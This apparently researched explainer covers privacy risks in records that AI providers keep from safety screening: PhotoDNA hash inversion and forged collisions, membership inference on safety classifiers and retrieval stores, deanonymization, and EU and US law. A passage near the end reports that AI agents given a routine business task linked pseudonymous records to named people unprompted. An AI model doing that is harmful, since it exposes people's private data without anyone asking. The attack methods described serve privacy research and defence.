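*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function that produces the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. This description makes it possible to recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash, in seconds or minutes on a laptop.

This partly answers Steinebach's question. The paper's method solves for a picture that fits the hash and apparently doesn't need a network trained on similar pictures, so the shapes must come from the hash. The security news site CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the paper's attacks, which also include false matches, affect the version now in use, but it didn't report which ones.

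Image generators have improved since Athalye's attack, and a newer one might turn those rough shapes into a convincing photograph, though it could still be the wrong image. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators, to attack neural hash functions built for image search. The resulting pictures are high in quality, but they show what is typical of a category, not the particular image behind one hash. The paper doesn't test PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash.

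Microsoft's claim is therefore wrong as written, since people have recreated rough images from PhotoDNA hashes. An attacker with the PhotoDNA hash of the photo of the sister could probably learn that it shows one person, roughly where she stands and which parts of the scene are dark, but probably not who she is. They would learn much less from a NeuralHash.

### What kind of picture it was

An attacker may only want to know what sort of picture someone uploaded. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier to guess this from the picture's NeuralHash alone. With 1,000 possible classes, it was right 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. With 85 broader categories, its ten best guesses included the correct category 39% of the time.

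The classifier recognised some kinds of picture much more easily than others. It correctly identified 52% of the pictures of websites, which matters for AI services because people often upload screenshots. Struppek and colleagues think that one hash reveals too little to be a serious problem, but that a large set from one user might expose the general content of their pictures. Athalye cites a 2019 study, done with Microsoft, that found PhotoDNA resistant to this kind of classification, but that result is hard to reconcile with the later reconstructions.

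Someone who already has a copy of the photo can learn much more. A relative could hash their copy of the sister's photo and compare the result with the stored hash. The two hashes would probably match even if a messaging app had compressed the relative's copy.

Stored image hashes may pose the greatest risk to people who submit them for protection. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people report intimate images taken of them when they were under 18. The user's device computes a PDQ hash of each image and sends only the hash to NCMEC, which received 89,000 hashes in 2023. NCMEC promised users on the site that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice to dispute this and got no reply. They recommend treating the hashes almost as carefully as the images, and suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let a platform learn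 which reported hashes match its own images without seeing the rest.

### Accidental matches

As Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel point out, longer hashes would reduce false matches between different pictures at the price of revealing more about each one.

Published false-match rates are very low, but there are reasons to doubt them. In 2023 the European Commission put PhotoDNA's rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, one of PhotoDNA's creators, who didn't explain how he had arrived at it. Steinebach mentions an NCMEC claim of less than 1 in a trillion and suspects that it is unrealistically low.

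Small tests can't check such claims. Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (*Squint Hard Enough*, 2023) chose their thresholds by comparing 157 different pictures with each other. The closest two were 92 bits apart under PDQ, so the researchers set the threshold at 90 and saw no false matches, but 157 pictures form only about 12,000 pairs.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared nearly 20 billion pairs of celebrity portraits. With PhotoDNA, they found 32 false matches at a threshold of 175 and one at 150. The single match gives a rate of about 1 in 20 billion, though a rate based on one event could easily be several times too high or too low. Heavy blurring raised the number of NeuralHash collisions from 12 to 270.

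PhotoDNA also missed more true matches at the lower threshold. Of about 4,600 pictures that should have matched another, it missed 24% at a threshold of 150 and 18% at 175. The test was harsh because it counted two photos of the same person in a very similar pose as copies, which probably explains some of the misses.

### A worked example of false matches

A rate of 1 in 20 billion sounds negligible, but it applies to one comparison, and a provider compares each upload with every entry on its list. If the list has L entries and the rate per comparison is q, the chance that an innocent upload matches something is about

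f = L × q

Let r be the share of uploads that really are copies of listed images and s the share of those copies that the system catches. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a match is real is

P(real | match) = s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

Suppose a provider checks 100 million uploads against a list of one million hashes, and 10,000 of the uploads are copies of listed images. The table uses the rates that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel measured on portraits. The last two rows cover the case where only one upload in a hundred is as similar to the listed images as those portraits are to each other, and the rest never match by accident.

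| Threshold | Uploads that resemble the list | Real matches | False matches | Share of matches that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | All | 7,590 | 5,100 | 60% |
| 175 | All | 8,220 | 163,000 | 5% |
| 150 | 1 in 100 | 7,590 | 51 | 99% |
| 175 | 1 in 100 | 8,220 | 1,630 | 83% |

The last two rows are more realistic, since most uploads aren't close-up portraits and the researchers found no false matches among pictures without people. Even so, 1 match in 6 would be false at the higher threshold. Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, lower than the rate in any row, but that figure comes from a system with human reviewers and may leave out mistakes that nobody appealed.

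The provider should expect about 2,000 false matches if the claimed "1 in 50 billion" is the rate per comparison, but none if it is the rate per upload.

A system can guard against accidental matches by waiting for several before it acts. Apple's engineers said that its planned scanner, which the company withdrew after strong criticism, would have acted only after about 30 matches on one account. Thirty independent accidental matches are almost impossible, but a photo library may contain hundreds of similar portraits of one person, and accidental matches among those wouldn't be independent. The threshold would also work poorly for an AI provider, because many users upload only one or two pictures.

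### Deliberate collisions

Someone can also alter a harmless picture until its hash matches that of an illegal one, then send it to a victim who uploads it without knowing about the match. Struppek and colleagues showed this for NeuralHash, using 20,580 dog photos in place of illegal images. They could make about 90% of 10,000 ordinary pictures match the hash of one of the dog photos, often with hardly noticeable changes.

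Prokos and colleagues did the same for PhotoDNA and PDQ, with 30 random pairs of pictures. Their altered pictures reached the matching threshold for 17 of the pairs under PhotoDNA and all 30 under PDQ, and refined versions of the attack worked on up to 90% of PhotoDNA pairs. The attacker needed only the hash of the target picture, so a leaked list of hashes would be enough to carry out the attack.

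Madden and colleagues tried 100 pictures and reported no successes, but under a much stricter test. They required the two hashes to differ in less than 10% of their bits, or about 26 bits for PDQ, where Prokos and colleagues allowed 90. They also limited how much the picture could change and how often the attacker could run the hash function. With more time, Prokos and colleagues could make the hashes identical, but the altered pictures were visibly noisy.

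The 2026 work has largely settled the argument for PhotoDNA. Deryck and colleagues used a personal laptop to produce pictures with exactly the same hash, with success rates close or equal to 100%. For PDQ, the answer still depends on the threshold a provider chooses, and providers don't publish their thresholds.

These attacks do limited harm while the provider has the picture, because a reviewer can see at once that it is innocent. Prokos and colleagues make this point about scanning on a company's own servers, but they also warn that providers often ban the accounts they report, even when the police find the match was false.

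### Hashes as evidence after deletion

Suppose a provider's log shows that on 4 March an account uploaded an image whose PhotoDNA hash matched entry 4,071 on a list of illegal images, and the provider has since deleted the image. The user may have sent an ordinary portrait that matched by accident, or a picture that someone had doctored to incriminate them. The log would look the same as if they had sent the illegal image. They could defend themselves by producing the original file and showing that it has the stored hash, but many people won't have kept it.

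A guilty user could exploit the same gap by claiming that the match was an accident, or by producing an innocent-looking picture with the stored hash and saying they had sent that. Deryck and colleagues have shown that someone can make such a picture after the fact, so the hash alone isn't enough to refute the story. The absence of a match also doesn't prove that a user never sent a listed image, because PhotoDNA missed many near-identical pictures in the portrait test.

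Appeals have the same problem, since a reviewer who has only a hash can do little more than repeat the original comparison. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't publish how many of them involved hash matches.

When the law requires a provider to report and preserve a flagged image, investigators can check the image itself. Uncertainty about what an image showed is a more serious problem when a provider logs a match but doesn't report it, or when the hash of an ordinary image later turns up in a lawsuit.

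A provider could make its records more reliable by storing the distance as well as the word "match", because an accidental match is far more likely just under the threshold than near zero. In the portrait test, the closest false match under PhotoDNA was at a distance of 144. A small distance doesn't rule out a deliberate collision, though.

Storing the file's SHA-256 hash would deal with that too, as long as somebody still has the file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a user who produced the right file would prove what they had sent. If the list also contained SHA-256 hashes, a match would show that the upload was an identical copy of the illegal image, but compressed or resized copies wouldn't match. Storing the hash would also let anyone who had the record and the original file of the sister's photo prove that this user had uploaded it.

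## Membership inference and linking records to people

A provider that trains a safety classifier on flagged prompts and then deletes the prompts still has the classifier, whose weights depend in part on the deleted text. Anthropic, for example, has reserved the right to train safety models on flagged consumer chats and set no limit on how long it could keep the models. It said it would train on business customers' prompts only with their permission and after removing identifying details.

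Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It doesn't recover text, so the attacker must already have a copy of the suspected conversation and learns only what the provider did with it. If a classifier's examples of distress came from flagged chats, an attacker who finds that a conversation was among them learns that the provider flagged it. An attacker without the text would first have to reconstruct it from the classifier, as Zhang and colleagues did with ordinary text classifiers.

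### The likelihood-ratio test

Training reduces a model's errors on its training examples, so in the simplest test the attacker guesses that any text the model classifies very confidently was in the training set. This works badly because some texts are easy to classify. A competent classifier will give "I want to kill myself" a high self-harm score whether or not it trained on that sentence.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* by measuring how hard each item is. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps.

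1. The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target, half of them with the item in the training data and half without it. Most of the paper's tests used 256.
2. The attacker records the probability p that each shadow model gives the item's correct label and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the item and another to those that didn't.
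4. The attacker queries the target model, computes its φ and compares how well the two curves explain it.

The comparison is a ratio:

Λ = P(φ | trained on the item) / P(φ | not trained on it)

A Λ far above 1 suggests that the item was in the training data. To save computation, the attacker can train only models without the item and check whether the target model is unusually confident compared with them. At a low rate of false alarms, this version found at most 20% fewer members than the full attack.

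### Why researchers report low false-positive rates

The true-positive rate is the share of real training items that an attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other items that it wrongly labels as training items. Carlini and colleagues argue that a true-positive rate means little unless the false-positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%. They imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first attack exposes anyone.

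On an image classifier, the simple test was right about 60% of the time, but among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training data, only 48% actually were. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of that classifier's training images and 1.4% of a small language model's training sentences.

Many studies also report the AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training item above a randomly chosen item from outside the training set. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing attacks, but an attack with a high AUC can still perform poorly at low false-positive rates.

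### Language models

Even the strongest test works only moderately well on language models trained in the usual way on huge amounts of text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA at a realistic scale. When they trained each model on each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size, and larger models weren't consistently easier to attack. When they halved the data for one model and trained it on each text twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

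Repetition matters because developers often fine-tune (further train) a model by going over a small dataset several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, attacked a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and identified 66.3% of the training items at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best earlier method identified 17.5% at the same rate. Their method, which needs no shadow models, checks whether the model gives the correct token an unusually high probability even where it predicts a different one.

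A safety classifier usually gives an attacker much less information than a model that returns probabilities for every token, because it returns only one or a few scores for a whole text. In Novak and Abusaqer's *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers* (2026), a simple membership inference test barely beat guessing, with AUCs of 0.56 and 0.58 on two classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive.

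### Safety classifiers

Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, ran the first systematic tests on safety classifiers. They fine-tuned four open language models, three from Meta and one from Google, to sort text into safe and unsafe. Their attacker could see the classifier's probabilities and had a second classifier, trained on similar data, as a reference. The membership score is a simplified form of LiRA:

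s = log f(x) − log f_ref(x)

Here f(x) and f_ref(x) are the probabilities that the target and the reference give the correct label for text x. The table shows the share of training texts that this attack identified at a false-positive rate of 5%. Random guessing would identify 5%. Each range covers the four models. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights unchanged.

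| What the classifier read | Training texts found, LoRA | Training texts found, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 9–17% | 33–49% |
| Conversations of several turns | 11–13% | 1–12% |
| Several conversations by one user | 7–19% | 7–15% |
| A mixture of all three | 9–14% | 20–30% |

Hughes and colleagues then found that the attack works best on ambiguous texts. The reference classifier is usually unsure about these, so a confident answer from the target suggests that it has memorised the text. On easy texts both classifiers are confident, so comparing them reveals nothing. The researchers picked the ambiguous texts with a third classifier trained on separate data. The prompt about the sister is probably ambiguous for a self-harm classifier, because it mentions suicide but the user isn't the one in danger.

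Their main result is that the attack recovered 19% of the conversations flagged for distress at a false-positive rate of 5%, which they describe as 3.5 times as many as existing methods. But they also report 18.9% for one classifier of this type with the ordinary attack, which doesn't select ambiguous texts, so it's unclear how much the selection added here.

The gain is clearer in their test on depression screening. They trained each classifier on 2,000 posts to recognise posts from a Reddit forum about depression. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the ordinary attack identified 5% to 8% of the training posts, while the attack on ambiguous posts identified 31% to 38% of those it selected. But it selected only 20 posts per label. If that means 40 training posts and 40 others for each classifier, one false alarm would give a rate of 2.5%, so a rate of 1% means there were none. With so few posts,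 the true false-positive rate could easily be several times higher than 1%.

How a developer trains the classifier changes the risk. Examples of people in crisis are rare, so a developer may repeat them to balance the training data. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating texts two or four times raised the AUC on ambiguous texts by 0.11 to 0.14 on average. Adding paraphrases instead lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.10 and made the classifier more accurate.

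A provider can also add random noise to the classifier's output. Small amounts of noise lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.05 and accuracy by less than one point. But the provider's own staff can still run the classifier without the noise.

Hughes and colleagues didn't test any company's deployed classifier. Their training sets had between 800 and 5,000 examples, and some of the conversations were synthetic. A provider's classifier may train on far more text, which would probably make each example harder to detect. Outsiders also usually can't see a provider's internal screening scores, only that a request was refused.

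### What a positive result is worth

By Bayes' rule, the confidence an attacker should have in a positive result depends on the prior probability π that the text was in the training data:

confidence = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Suppose an attack correctly flags 1% of training texts (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and wrongly flags 0.1% of other texts (its false-positive rate, or FPR). If half the candidate texts were in the training data, a flagged text has a 91% chance of being one of them. If only one candidate in a thousand was, the chance is about 1%. Among a million such candidates, the attack would correctly flag 10 training texts and wrongly flag 999 others.

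| Attack | TPR at FPR | Confidence from an even prior | From 1 in 100 | From 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1% at 0.1% | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Distress classifier (Hughes and colleagues) | 19% at 5% | 79% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Depression classifier, ambiguous posts (Hughes and colleagues) | 31% at 1% | 97% | 24% | 3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 (Ilić and colleagues) | 66.3% at 1% | 99% | 40% | 6% |

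A provider with hundreds of millions of users flags and trains on a small fraction of their chats, so the prior probability that an arbitrary chat was used for training is far below one in a thousand. If someone tested random chats, almost all the positive results would be false. The prior is much higher for a chat that led to a warning or a ban, and a user who received one might well run the test to find out whether the provider trained on a chat they had deleted.

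Real attackers also have to set their threshold without knowing the target's training data. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, set thresholds from shadow models alone, mostly on image classifiers. In one test they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. With a 1% prior probability of membership, a positive result was right about 67% of the time, though this varied widely between target models. When they repeated the process, the attack identified largely different items as members.

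They also found that ordinary precautions against overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely, greatly weaken the attack. On one set of images, these precautions cut the share of training items the attack found at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 10.3% to 2.7%. Also starting from a pretrained model cut it to 0.5% and made the classifier more accurate. Providers have good commercial reasons to do both. But Hughes and colleagues' classifiers leaked even though they started from pretrained models, so doing that isn't enough when the training set is small.

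### Membership in a retrieval database

An attacker can run a similar test on a database of embeddings. In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot uses embeddings to find relevant documents in a private store and bases its answers on them. The attacker wants to know whether a particular document is in the store.

*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has a copy of the document but can only ask the chatbot questions.

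1. A language model writes five questions that the document answers, and a short summary of it to put before each question so that the system retrieves the right document.
2. The attacker asks the questions and splits each answer into sentences.
3. A second model checks whether the document logically supports any sentence in the answer.
4. Each supported answer adds a point, each "I don't know" subtracts one, and the attacker averages the points.

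A high average suggests that the document is in the store. Checking for logical support works better than measuring similarity, because a chatbot can write something on the right topic from general knowledge.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on collections of research papers on nutrition, COVID-19 and other scientific subjects, with four language models writing the answers. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified between 30.6% and 90.6% of the stored documents. The questions look normal, so GPT-4 caught only about 6% of them when used to screen for attacks.

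The attacker may not need the exact text. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) tested systems that retrieve earlier examples to guide their answers, and found that membership tests could still work when the attacker had only a paraphrase.

These results apply to the counselling app more than to its provider. If the app searched past sessions to help it answer new users, someone with a copy of a session could ask about its details and see whether the app's answers reflected them. This would be easier with a long session than with the one sentence about the sister, which has few details to ask about. If the app searched only the current user's own sessions, the attack would fail. It also doesn't work on the provider's safety records, because nobody outside the provider can query them. Someone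 who has stolen the embeddings can check a guess against them directly, without using a chatbot. *Embedding Inference Attack* points out that knowing which encoder a system uses makes membership tests on its database possible.

### Joining accounts through hashes and identifiers

No published study appears to have linked people through records left over from safety screening. The evidence on linkage comes from film ratings, forum posts, search histories and chat transcripts, so applying it to scores, hashes and stored embeddings is extrapolation.

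Equal hashes are the most direct way to link records to a person. If someone pastes the same 200-word description of themselves into a work account and a private account, the two hashes will be equal unless the provider uses a different key for each account. Hardly anyone else would have sent that text, so the two accounts almost certainly belong to the same person.

Common prompts can also link accounts when several match. If one account in 1,000 has sent a particular prompt, a match on it is only weak evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. But if people choose prompts independently, an unrelated account has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching on three such prompts. Among 100 million accounts, about 0.1 would be expected to match by chance. These choices often aren't independent, though. For example, a class of students may all paste in the same three homework questions.

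The hashed email addresses that OpenAI suggests as user IDs can cause the same problem. If a counselling app and a dating app both send a plain SHA-256 hash of the same email address, anyone who sees both sets of records can tell that one person uses both apps. Anyone with a list of email addresses can also hash them and match the results to the identifiers to find out who the users are. A developer can prevent both by hashing with its own secret key.

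### Similar embeddings

The best evidence about embeddings comes from Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had publicly linked them to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed the names and links, had a language model summarise each person's posts, and embedded the summaries. They then tried to find the right account for each profile among about 89,000.

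| Method | Accounts found when 90% of guesses are right | Accounts found when 99% of guesses are right |
|---|---|---|
| Closest embedding only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Language models choose among the 100 closest | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The embeddings were good at producing a shortlist, but confirming a match required reading the text. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into two periods at least a year apart. For about 80% of users, their comments from the other period were among the 15 closest of 10,000 candidates.

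If a provider kept only embeddings, an attacker could therefore narrow many people down to a shortlist but confidently match only a few. Even this probably overstates the risk, because each embedding in the study was made from a summary of a person's whole history, while a safety store would probably have one embedding per prompt. An attacker could average the embeddings from each account, but it's unclear how well this would work. Stored summaries of conversations would be much more useful to an attacker, since the language models in the study matched people by reading summaries.

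People who say more are easier to match. Lermen and colleagues also matched Reddit users between film forums by their opinions of films. When 90% of guesses had to be right, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The LinkedIn test was easier than most real cases, because people who publish a link between their accounts aren't trying to hide it.

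An embedding may also reveal some of a person's writing style, such as slang or unusual punctuation. Using that style to link stored embeddings to an author is possible but speculative. Paraphrases get similar embeddings, so much of the style is probably lost. Lermen and colleagues list style among the clues in people's posts, along with jobs, interests and accidental disclosures, so their results don't show how much style contributes.

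### Scores with times attached

A table of timestamped scores records someone's behaviour, even if it contains none of their words. Its closest published equivalent is the set of film ratings that Netflix released in 2006 with the names removed. Each row had a film, a rating and a date, much as a safety log has a category, a score and a time.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave AI agents a few of a person's film ratings, with some of the stars and dates changed, and asked them to find that person among 1,000 anonymous users. Given ratings of two films, an agent using GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for a method that specialists had designed for this dataset. Given ratings of eight films, it was right 99% of the time.

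Safety scores identify people less well than films do. There are thousands of films but perhaps a dozen categories of harm, and most prompts score close to zero in all of them. The times are more revealing. Suppose a log covers a million accounts under random IDs, and each sends ten prompts a day, spread evenly over 1,000 waking minutes. About 1% of the accounts are then active in any given minute. The number of strangers who were active in all of k known minutes is about

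1,000,000 × 0.01^k

If someone knows three of the minutes when a person used the service, about one stranger's records will still match, but with five, the chance that any stranger's match is one in 10,000. An employer could easily know more than five, because its network logs may show when each employee's computer contacted the service. If it also obtained the supposedly anonymous safety log, it could find an employee's rows and read any self-harm labels in them.

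Real people's activity is less evenly spread than in this example, so an attacker would need a few more known times. If the log stored only the date, the match would fail here, because every account is active every day. A provider that counts repeated violations over a week could still do so with only the date.

### From a transcript to a name

The text of a conversation, even without names, is a better clue to its author than any score. Anthropic published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works. Lermen and colleagues identified nine of 33 scientists and made two other identifications that looked wrong. They judged the matches by hand, so none of these counts is certain.

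Ko and colleagues tried the same on real ChatGPT conversations. They chose 30 that raised privacy issues from 1,916 sessions and masked names, email addresses and file paths. Their agent named one person, correctly. It narrowed the possibilities by location, employer, research topic and publications, then matched the timing of events in the chats to a public career history. The other conversations contained too little information for it to name anyone. The logs came from a group of at most 12 people, so the researchers could check the answer, but a result from such a small group is weak evidence of how often this would work in general.

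The agents also identified people when nobody had asked them to. Ko and colleagues built small pairs of tables, one with identities and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. They then asked the agents a routine business question that needed both tables. Agents using Claude 4.5 linked the person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, and those using GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the average for Claude 4.5 from 77% to 7% and made it slightly worse at the task.

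A provider's analyst could therefore identify people unintentionally, for example by asking an agent to compare a table of pseudonymous safety scores with a customer list. This hasn't been tested on safety logs, but the models in these studies are about a year old, and newer ones are probably better at this kind of matching. Lermen and colleagues paid only $1 to $4 for each person their agent tried to identify on the open web.

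## How the law treats scores, embeddings and hashes

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a stored score, embedding or hash is personal data if it relates to someone whom the holder or another person could identify. The person it relates to may then have a right to have it erased. If nobody could identify them, the GDPR doesn't apply and the provider can keep the record indefinitely. The United States has no single test like this, and some of its rules depend on how a company produced the record.

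### What counts as personal data in the EU

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The information must first relate to a person, through its content, purpose or effect. A self-harm score meets this condition because it describes what someone wrote and the provider may use it to decide whether to block them.

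The person must also be identified or identifiable. To the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people so that they can be treated differently, which doesn't require a name. In one of its examples, an advertising company knows web users only by codes computed from their devices. It still identifies them, because it uses the codes to choose which adverts each person sees. A provider that counts violations under a random account ID identifies users in much the same way.

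If nobody has identified the person yet, the question is whether someone could, using means "reasonably likely to be used". Cost, time and the available technology all matter. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ignores a means of identification if the risk is insignificant in practice, for example because the law prohibits it or because it would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB reads these exceptions narrowly:

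- A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't count as a legal prohibition.
- A holder shouldn't rely on the argument that nobody has a motive to identify people.
- The possible attackers may include rogue employees, hackers and the person's own partner or friends.
- Data that is anonymous today can become personal data as techniques improve.

The last point matters for embeddings, because attacks on them have improved quickly.

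### The same record in different hands

The CJEU ruled on data without names in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (EDPS v SRB, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte with a random code in place of each author's name. Only the SRB could link the codes to the authors. Some authors complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

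The Court held that the comments were personal data for the SRB. They could be non-personal for Deloitte only if Deloitte could not undo the protection and the protection also stopped it from identifying authors in other ways, such as cross-checking the comments against other data. The Court rejected the EU data protection supervisor's argument that data like this is personal for everyone as long as somebody has the information to link it to a person.

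The Court held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the data was personal data for the SRB when it collected the comments. The SRB therefore had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

A provider that has the account database therefore can't make a score anonymous for itself by filing it under a code. The scores may not be personal data for a research partner that can't link them to accounts, but the provider would still have to tell users about the partner. If the partner then passed the scores to someone who could identify the users, the scores would be personal data for that recipient and, indirectly, for the partner.

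### How regulators apply the ruling

The EDPB had taken a stricter view in its January 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details with a code and storing the linking information separately. The EDPB (2025) wrote that data someone could link back to a person using additional information is still personal data, even when another party holds that information. After EDPS v SRB, this does not hold as a general rule. The EDPB was still working on the guidelines in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

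The July 2026 draft on anonymisation accepts the ruling but limits its effect on contractors. Under the draft, a company that processes data on behalf of another must judge whether the data is personal from the other company's position. If the counselling app can identify its users, the records a contractor handles for it are personal data for the contractor too. The draft isn't final, and the public consultation on it ran until 30 October 2026.

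The draft also gives three tests for whether data is anonymous. Data that passes all three can safely be considered anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further assessment. The safety records in the last column are the most likely to fail.

| Test | Data fails if | Safety record at risk |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | One person has a unique combination of values | A series of scores with exact times |
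| No linkage | Someone can match it to the same person's data elsewhere | A plain hash of an email address |
| No inference | It reveals something specific about one person that general knowledge wouldn't | An embedding that someone can turn back into text |

A trained classifier may fail the third test. In one EDPB example, someone can infer from a supposedly anonymous dataset that a man called Alex belonged to a rowing club. But an inference counts only if the attacker can be reasonably confident in it. In another example, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell which employee's salary they got right, so the data passes.

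Membership inference on randomly chosen chats probably doesn't identify anyone by this standard, because almost all positive results would be false. The answer is less clear for chats that led to a ban, where a positive result is much more likely to be right.

### Labels that reveal a health condition

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and a few other subjects. A company can process this data only under one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent, and its own legitimate interests aren't on the list.

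In August 2022 the CJEU ruled in case C-184/20 that data can be sensitive even if it reveals sensitive information only indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests online, including his partner's name. Readers could work out his sexual orientation from the name, so the Court treated publishing it as processing sensitive data. In October 2024 the Court ruled that orders placed with an online pharmacy were health data, even for medicines that don't need a prescription and even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

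On this reasoning, a self-harm label attached to an account is probably health data. A user who asked about their sister is like the pharmacy customer, because the label suggests that either the user or the sister is unwell without showing which. The label would probably be health data even if it were wrong. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the rule applies whether or not the information is correct or the company wanted to learn it.

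The Meta ruling leaves a provider little room to object that this would make nearly every chat log sensitive, or that the Lithuanian case was about publishing a name to the world rather than keeping an internal record. The objection still has practical force. A provider could ask a user for explicit consent, but the user can withdraw it and can't give it on the sister's behalf.

### When the GDPR requires erasure

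If a score or embedding is personal data, the right to erasure applies to it, so deleting only the prompt isn't enough. A person can use this right only in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep it after the person objects. The company can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim, or if EU or national law requires it to keep the data.

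The company must also delete personal data it no longer needs, even if nobody asks it to. Anthropic keeps the scores of flagged consumer chats for up to seven years, so it would have to explain why it still needs a score in the seventh year. It might have a good reason for an account with repeated weapons requests, but it is unlikely to have one for a single borderline flag.

Anonymising data may count as erasing it. Austria's regulator accepted this in 2018 in a case about an insurance company. The EDPB leaves the question open, noting that it doesn't interpret laws that require erasing the original data in its anonymisation guidelines.

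### The proposal to redefine personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes to EU digital law. The proposal added three sentences to the definition of personal data, as Millendorf describes in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. The first two broadly restated the ruling in EDPS v SRB that information isn't personal for everyone just because somebody can identify the person, and isn't personal for a company that can't identify them. The third would have reversed part of that ruling by providing that information doesn't become personal for a company just because a later recipient can identify the person.

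The member states no longer support this change. The Council of the EU, which represents their governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. The EDPB and the data protection supervisor had also opposed the Commission's wording. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its position, so for now the definition is unchanged and EDPS v SRB applies.

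### Hashes, codes and inferences in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false privacy promises. In July 2024 its staff published *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*, which argues that a hash can act as a lasting identifier and warns companies not to call hashed data anonymous. A staff statement isn't binding law, but the FTC had already brought cases on this basis. In 2023 it accused the online counselling company BetterHelp of sending Facebook its users' hashed email addresses, which Facebook could match to accounts. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million.

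The FTC has also required a company to delete embeddings. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts but kept them. Everalbum had to delete the photos, the face embeddings it had made without users' express consent, and the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures. The settlement doesn't create a general duty, but a provider that breaks a promise to delete prompts could face similar terms.

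HIPAA, the health-privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It stops protecting patient data once the holder has de-identified it. One of the two ways to do this is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, account numbers and all dates more specific than the year. A clinic using this method would have to cut "self-harm, 0.93, 4 March 2026, account 5512" down to "self-harm, 0.93, 2026".

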